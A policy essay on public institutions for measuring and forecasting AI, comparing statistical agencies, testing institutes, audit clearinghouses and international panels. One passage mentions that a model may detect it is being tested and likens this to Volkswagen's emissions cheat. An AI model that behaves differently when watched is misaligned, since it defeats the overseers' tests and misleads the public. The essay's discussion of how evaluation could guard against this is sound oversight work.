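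For AI, governments have relied more on scenarios. Before the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, Britain's Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for 2030. They ranged from "AI Disappoints" to a world in which highly capable systems are hard to control. The office stressed that they were not predictions.

In early 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, set out four plausible paths for AI to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. But a minister choosing between a small retraining scheme and a large one also needs to know which path is most likely. The OECD also publishes indicators that rate AI on five-level scales for nine kinds of human ability, such as language and problem solving. If the OECD updates these often enough, they could show whether progress is shifting from one path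 to another.

The US defence act for the 2026 budget year told the defence secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026 to study AI systems more advanced than any in existence, including artificial general intelligence. The committee must analyse how such systems may develop and what rivals are doing, recommend policy for the military, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. It can ask for classified intelligence that no public panel sees, but the act does not by itself give it access to developers' internal test results.

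AI may make forecasting cheaper for all these bodies. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that by May 2026, AI systems on the forecasting website Metaculus were approaching the accuracy of its users' combined forecast but were still far behind its professional forecasters. A government could use such systems to update thousands of forecasts every day. On questions about AI itself, however, it would be relying on one company's product to predict the success of that company and its rivals, so officials would need to compare several systems and track their accuracy.

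### From a forecast to a decision

There is little public evidence that any of these programmes changed a particular decision about AI. The compute threshold in President Biden's 2023 order is one of the clearer cases of a forecast shaping policy, because its drafters set it for a generation of models that did not yet exist.

Forecasts affect decisions more regularly when someone has a duty to act on them. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, for example, has an inflation target to meet and uses a forecast when it votes on interest rates on scheduled dates. Usually no one has to make a scheduled decision based on AI forecasts.

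Even a low probability can justify action. If a precaution costs £5 million and would prevent a loss of £100 million, it is worth taking whenever the chance of that loss is above 5%. Suppose superforecasters put the chance at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%, the same figures they gave for the Olympiad. Only the experts' forecast would justify the precaution. If the loss didn't happen, the two groups' Brier scores would hardly differ, so a government that picks its forecasters by average score alone may pick the wrong ones for rare disasters.

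Early-warning indicators avoid some of this difficulty because officials don't have to predict when a danger will arrive. They agree in advance what to measure, who will measure it, what level triggers a response and what that response will be. For example, a health ministry and a testing centre could agree that if a model completes a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, hospitals will receive a warning and money for urgent repairs within two weeks.

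The test needs enough attempts to make the trigger reliable. A model with a true success rate of 20% would set off the current trigger 32% of the time by luck, and a model with a rate of 50% would fail to set it off 5% of the time. With 40 attempts and a trigger of 12 successes, false alarms fall to about 9% and misses to less than 1%. The centre also has to keep the test private and replace it before the best models reach 100%, using both versions for a while so that the trigger still marks the same level of ability.

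Agreeing beforehand on how to respond to a result matters because people tend to reinterpret results they find inconvenient. A developer may argue that the test was unrealistic, and a minister may prefer to wait for another study. Officials should still be able to override the plan, but only if they give a written reason.

Governments could do the same with developers' forecasts. Companies already use smaller training runs to predict a model's performance before spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training it. A government could ask for those predictions in confidence, along with the scores the company expects on a few agreed tests, and compare them with the finished model's results. Officials would get months of warning about new capabilities, and after two or three models they would know which companies' predictions to trust.

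## Which public institutions could do the measuring?

Public institutions differ in what they can find out and whether they can publish the results, so it matters which one runs the surveys, tests and early-warning indicators. The closest precedent comes from energy policy in the 1970s, when the US government found that it depended on the oil industry's own figures.

### Oil figures after 1973

In October 1973 Arab oil producers stopped exports to the United States because it had supported Israel in the Yom Kippur War. The average price of American crude oil rose from $3.58 a barrel in 1972 to $9.07 in 1974. Officials considering rationing needed to know how much oil the country had, but large oil companies held much of that information and reported it voluntarily. *The U.S. Energy Information Administration* (Lawson, Holt and Ratner, 2020), a report by Congress's research service, describes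 how little people trusted those figures. S. David Freeman, who directed an energy project at the Ford Foundation, told senators that the industry supplying the government's estimates was "not exactly losing money these days", and rumours spread that full tankers were waiting offshore.

The government had plenty of energy statistics, but in 1970 eight federal agencies were collecting them, each for its own purposes, and most came out between a month and a year late. At least 25 of the 39 permanent committees in Congress held hearings on the energy crisis between 1973 and 1975, according to Kemp. Some oil companies used these hearings to ask for compulsory reporting. A Gulf Oil manager said the gaps in the data could not be filled any other way. Companies that the public suspected of hoarding had something to gain from letting a trusted body count their stocks.

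In 1974 Congress created the Federal Energy Administration, which could demand records from anyone involved in energy supply or "major energy consumption". The agency also ran energy policy, and members of Congress doubted that it would produce objective statistics about its own work. So in 1976 Congress gave it a separate statistics office, with a professionally qualified director who could issue reports without anyone's approval. In 1977 Congress moved the office's work to the Energy Information Administration (EIA), part of the new Department of Energy.

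The Energy Information Administration (EIA) can issue subpoenas, require answers under oath and enter business premises to inspect stocks and records. Each major energy producer must also send it a financial report at least once a year. Oil companies contested the powers of the new Department of Energy, and the cases listed with EIA's founding law in the U.S. Code include one that Shell took to a federal appeals court in 1980.

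The head of EIA still doesn't need any other official to approve the content of a statistical report or forecast. EIA says that publishing its methods has also helped it win trust. But the law does not protect its budget, which fell from $247 million in 1980 to $121 million in 1984, in 2020 dollars. Independence doesn't guarantee good forecasts either. At a hearing in 2017, Senator Martin Heinrich complained that EIA had "spectacularly" underestimated the growth of clean energy.

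Companies can ask EIA to keep information confidential if they show that it is proprietary, and EIA publishes much of its data only as totals. If EIA does not promise to use a survey's answers only for statistics, as with the planned survey on data centres, it has to share them with other Energy Department offices that need them. Legislators designing an AI agency would have to choose between limiting survey answers to statistical use and sharing them with other offices.

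### What carries over to AI

Most of these legal provisions would work for AI with few changes. A law could let an agency demand records of chips, spending and use, publish without clearance, and protect trade secrets. Official statistics can also be quick once a system exists. EIA publishes oil and gas figures every week, according to the American Statistical Association's *Energy Information Administration*, and collects some data hourly. Monthly figures on computing use from a few developers would be easier to process.

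Starting a new survey takes much longer. EIA began its data centre pilots in March 2026, and the first national survey will run in 2027 and ask about 2026. The White House budget office must approve each new form and renew its approval every three years. In early 2024 EIA tried to save time with an emergency survey of bitcoin miners' electricity use. The mining company Riot Platforms and a Texas industry association sued on 22 February. The government settled on 1 March on terms that the law firm Baker McKenzie (2024) calls very favourable to the plaintiffs, and EIA dropped the survey. Congress could prevent such delays by allowing an AI agency to add urgent questions first and take public comments afterwards.

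EIA's founders also had an easier subject in some ways. A barrel is a standard unit, and an inspector can measure how much oil is in a tank, but finding a model on a company's servers doesn't show an inspector what the model can do. An agency modelled on EIA would therefore be well suited to measuring chips, electricity, spending and the volume of use, but poorly suited to measuring capabilities. National totals would also conceal individual companies' figures less well, because there are so few frontier developers.

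### Crash tests and the Office of Technology Assessment

The US road safety agency has published crash-test results for new cars since the late 1970s. It buys the cars from dealers, so a manufacturer can't send it a specially strengthened one. The first tests were at 35 miles an hour, while the legal standard required cars to pass at only 30. Since the 1990s the agency has summarised the results in stars, and carmakers advertise good ratings. American manufacturers still certify their own cars as meeting the legal standards, and the agency checks a sample.

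A testing institute can likewise buy access to a released AI model without the developer's permission, but not to an unreleased one. The developer may also update the model a week after the test, whereas a car stays the same. Another problem is that a model may detect that it is being tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. Researchers had exposed the higher emissions by measuring exhaust fumes on ordinary roads. The equivalent for AI would be to compare test results with a sample of real use.

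Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which opened in 1974, instead explained technical subjects to legislators, drawing on existing research and advice from panels that included industry. Its board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party. It completed about 750 studies, which set out options rather than recommending one. A new Republican majority closed it in 1995 to cut Congress's own spending. Some members complained that its studies took too long to be useful, and some Republicans thought it was biased, partly because it had criticised Ronald Reagan's missile defence plans.

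Committees of Congress requested the office's studies, which gave it a much closer connection to decision-makers than most research bodies have. Congress still closed it when the majority changed. Closing it saved little money, since its budget was only about $22 million a year, but no outside group depended on its work every week the way oil traders depend on EIA's figures.

### Seven designs

The table compares seven kinds of institution that could measure AI. The ratings are judgements, and a well-written law could improve many of them.

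| Institution | Access | Skill | Speed | Independence from companies | Independence from politicians | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical agency | Strong for figures, none to models | Surveys and records | Slow to start, then regular | Strong | Fair, if nobody else clears its reports | Totals, on a schedule |
| Government testing institute | Usually by agreement | Strong if well funded | Days to weeks | Fair, because companies can refuse | Weak without a law of its own | Ministers can stop it |
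| Regulator with powers of inspection | Strong | Uneven | Slow if companies contest it | Fair | Varies | Decisions, little data |
| Security agency | By agreement, plus secret intelligence | Strong on hacking | Fast | Fair | Weak | Almost none |
| Federally funded research centre | Through the agency that pays it | Strong | Fast once under contract | Strong | Fair | Needs that agency's consent |
| Accredited private evaluators, paid through a neutral body | By contract or law | Strong but scarce | Weeks | Strong on fees, weaker on careers | Fair | Depends on the rules |
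| International panel | Published material | Strong at reviewing evidence | Yearly | Fair | Fair, though governments choose members | Full |

No design does well on every criterion. The statistical agency and the international panel are the most likely to publish, but they can't examine an unreleased model. The security agency knows the most about cyberattacks, but outsiders learn almost nothing from its work. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that under the White House's secret testing scheme, the public must take the government's and the companies' word for what happened.

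A testing institute like CAISSI depends on the companies' goodwill and concentrates on national security. Tech Policy Press calls for a public research body, independent of industry, that would also examine privacy and the reliability of information. Such a body would need either the power to compel access or enough money to test commercially available AI systems.

A regulator has that power, but companies may tell it less because it can punish them. Some in industry fear that any measurement will lead to regulation. The fear has some basis, since Whittlestone and Clark wanted measurement to help governments intervene earlier, although with a lighter touch than regulation. The history of oil suggests that measurement can continue without regulation. The United States ended its controls on oil prices in 1981 and still collects detailed data on the industry. Good figures can also show that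 a proposed rule is unnecessary. A government that wants candid answers can put statistics and enforcement in separate bodies, as Congress did with energy in 1976, and forbid the statistics body from passing individual companies' answers to the enforcement body.

Another objection is that public bodies may duplicate each other's work. 商傳媒 lists four American measures to survey or regulate data centres' electricity use: EIA's proposed survey, an extended form for electricity companies, a register of large users, and new reliability standards proposed by the organisation that writes rules for the power grid. EIA has a legal right to energy data held by other federal agencies, unless another law forbids it or sharing would seriously impair their work. A similar right for an AI agency would save companies from reporting the same figures several times. Repeating a test is still useful, because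 a second institute that gets the same result makes the first result more credible.

### Pay and the revolving door

EIA's 2020 budget for its own staff was about $151,000 per person. AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. If a testing institute paid 50 evaluators $150,000 each and had to raise that to $450,000 to compete, it would need another $15 million a year. That is more than the $10 million Congress gave CAISI's predecessor, but trivial for a frontier developer. A government can also borrow specialists for a year or two, or hire people who value public service and early access to new models more than a higher salary.

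Staff who move between evaluators and developers bring knowledge that outsiders lack, but the prospect of a job can also affect an evaluator's judgement. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines a developer offering an evaluator a job at four times the salary during the evaluation. Bak-Coleman finds that the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, cover current employment but not recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. The rules also let donors to an evaluator hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

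Requiring evaluators to disclose job offers, and barring them for a year from working for a developer they have tested, could close most of these gaps. The bar would make recruitment harder, so a government might have to pay evaluators during that year. If it employed 50 evaluators and a fifth left annually, paying those who left would cost $1.5 million a year at the lower salary rate. Bak-Coleman describes another pressure that disclosure rules can't remove: an evaluator who criticizes a developer may not get access next time. Removing that pressure would require a legal right to access or a neutral body that decides who gets it.

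### A clearinghouse for audits

Developers usually choose and pay their own evaluators. In September 2026, Anthropic said it would pay the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thought pooled or government funding would be better. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an AI Evaluator Forum open letter with more than 100 signatories, states that evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they examine. Accenture's role is hard to reconcile with this condition because it also sells its clients services based on Anthropic's models.

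The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes to separate the company from both choices. Its plan has four parts:

1. Congress sets up a clearinghouse through which the government directly oversees AI auditing firms.
2. The clearinghouse accredits auditors that meet minimum standards.
3. Developers that opt in pay fees, which finance the audits and help new auditing firms enter the market.
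4. The clearinghouse assigns an auditor to each audit, so that the developer cannot pick one.

How auditors are assigned matters because some are more thorough than others. Suppose ten accredited firms would find a particular serious flaw with probabilities of 50%, 55%, 60% and so on up to 95%. A developer that wanted to avoid bad findings would hire the first firm, which would find the flaw half the time. If the clearinghouse assigned firms at random, the flaw would be found 72.5% of the time. Random assignment would also change the firms' incentives, because when developers choose, the least thorough firm wins the most business and the others have a reason to become less thorough.

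Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a similar arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and repeated some of their measurements as a check. Auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers made all these changes together, so the experiment does not show how much random assignment achieved alone. Checking a smokestack again is also easier than checking whether an auditor got a model to perform as well as it can. But the experiment is good evidence that who pays an auditor, and how, affects what the auditor reports.

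Garcia and Siegel Singh, who wrote the proposal, prefer private auditors partly because of two recent Supreme Court cases. *Loper Bright* ended judges' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. Garcia and Siegel Singh expect such agencies to become less able to provide neutral technical oversight. But the clearinghouse would have the same problem, because a president who controlled it could influence which firms it accredited. Random assignment under published rules would at least be harder to manipulate than case-by-case decisions.

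The weakest part of the plan is that developers can opt out. A company that expects a bad report has the strongest reason to leave, and its rivals would then pay for a system that examines only them. Governments could counter this by buying AI only from participants. Illinois could go further and use the clearinghouse for the yearly audits it will require from 2028, for which developers can currently choose their own auditors. Companies may resist. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress asked regulators to study a similar system for credit-rating agencies, whose customers also choose who rates them, but the regulators never adopted it.

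Accreditation also needs enough qualified people. *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024), part of a US government report by the NTIA, notes warnings that the workforce for evaluating AI was too small and that auditors could be captured by the companies that hire them. Another part of the report, *Financial Assurance*, describes a proposal for AI audit boards like the one that oversees the auditors of public companies' accounts. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. That could happen if the standards covered only paperwork and a company could cite its clean audit in court.

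Other designs would give industry more influence. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led standards body for frontier AI. Lawfare compares it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers and is funded by them. Such a body could pay staff well and start quickly. However, the companies it examined would fund it, and allies might not accept an American, industry-funded organisation as an international standard-setter.

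### Research centres as assessors

Eleven days later the Federation of American Scientists published its other proposal, under which federally funded research centres would check the NSA's classified hacking tests. These centres are private, usually non-profit organisations that work for a government agency under long-term contracts. In 2021 Whittlestone and Clark had named MITRE, which runs several such centres, as a possible partner. The federation's candidates include one of MITRE's centres and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

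A centre would assess each model, and the agencies would still make the decision. The federation takes this division of labour from FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services. In FedRAMP, an outside assessor examines the service and officials decide, but the cloud company normally pays the assessor. The research centres would be more financially independent, because their contracts restrict outside work.

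The centres also avoid some of the recruitment problem, since their staff aren't civil servants and don't have to accept civil service pay. They already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, so the plan could start quickly. Their main weakness is that they depend on the Defense Department, which also buys AI from frontier developers and may not welcome a finding that delays a model it wants to use.

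Little would become public apart from the criteria for trusted partners. But without revealing any attack, a centre could publish how many models it had assessed and how often its result differed from the NSA's. If the two disagreed on three models out of ten, Congress would know that the tests were unreliable.

The two proposals suit different work. A clearinghouse could arrange routine audits of every large developer and publish the results, but it would probably be too slow and too open for a secret test with a 30-day limit. The research centres could handle a few sensitive models a year, but they would be a poor choice for examining how a company protects its customers' privacy.

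### What international bodies may collect

The *International AI Safety Report* reviews existing evidence from research papers, companies' published documents and whatever national institutes release. Its writers can't demand unpublished data, and they don't test models themselves or make policy recommendations. Governments nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the writers decide what the report contains. Because evidence goes out of date quickly, they issued two short updates between the first and second editions.

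The UN's scientific panel has a similar task and a wider membership. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, with 40 members who serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their countries. They summarise existing research once a year. They do not cover military uses, and they cannot require companies or governments to provide data. The panel gives countries without a testing institute a say in which questions it examines. But the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, voted against the appointment of its members in February 2026.

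The third body is a network of institutes that can run tests themselves. Ten members, including Britain, Japan, Kenya, the United States and the EU, formed what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in November 2024. Its members have tested the same models together to find out whether their methods give the same results, including in different languages. The network has no right of its own to access models. A member that tests a closed model under a confidentiality agreement can share the results only as far as the agreement allows, so joint work is easiest on open-weight models.

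An international body could collect more data if governments agreed to supply it. The oil crisis that led to EIA also led to the International Energy Agency, founded in 1974, whose members agreed to gather information from oil companies and pass it on. Governments could similarly require companies to report computing capacity and serious incidents within their borders, and send national totals to a common office. This would help track developers that rent computers abroad, since no single country can count all the computers they use. The arrangement would probably leave out China at first, as the energy agency did, and if a country had only one frontier developer, its national total would in effect reveal that company's secrets.

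### Combining the designs

Different questions need different combinations of institutions. To find out whether AI is reducing call-centre work, a statistical agency can link employers' survey answers to payroll records without access to a model. To find out whether a new model could break into hospital computer systems, a research centre or testing institute has to run the model within days. A regulator may then have to demand the developer's logs, and another country's institute can repeat the unclassified part of the test. Accredited auditors would check each year whether the developer's monitoring works as claimed.

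A government with little money can start smaller by funding extra projects in agencies that already do similar work, which was the minimum Whittlestone and Clark suggested. They also described a network of departments and universities coordinated by a central team. Their greatest fear was a measurement body unconnected to decisions, which the central team could prevent by keeping a list of who will use each figure and when. If no official can name a decision that a survey question would inform, the question probably isn't worth asking.

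The comparable costs vary widely:

| Institution or task | Existing example | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical agency | EIA, with 359 staff | $126.8 million in 2020 |
| Group of surveys | EIA's energy consumption and efficiency surveys | $13.3 million in 2020 |
| Testing institute | CAISSI's predecessor; UK AISI | $10 million; $80–90 million |
| Office advising legislators | Office of Technology Assessment | About $22 million before it closed in 1995 |
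| Overseer of auditors | The board that oversees auditors of American public companies | About $400 million in 2025 |

The last figure is much too high as an estimate for AI, because that board oversees hundreds of auditing firms but there are only a few frontier developers. No comparable public figures exist for a research centre's assessments or an international panel.

Companies also bear costs. According to Voltgrid News, EIA expects respondents to spend a total of 12,200 hours a year on its data centre survey, time it values at $1.16 million. That is about $830 per response, a negligible sum for a site with at least a megawatt of computers.

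Surveys on the scale of EIA's and a testing institute the size of UK AISI would together cost roughly $100 million a year. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about 13 hours. A 0.1% levy on Anthropic's revenue alone would raise about $68 million a year, and the same levy on every large developer would probably cover the full cost. A compulsory levy would also avoid the weakness of the clearinghouse's opt-in fee. But a body funded by a share of the industry's revenue has a small interest in the industry's growth, so Congress or a parliament would do better to collect the levy as a tax and set the body's budget separately.

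A testing institute can begin with models anyone can buy while surveys get under way and legislators debate access to other models. The law should guarantee the institute's right to publish before its first critical report, because a government will be less willing to grant that right after reading one.
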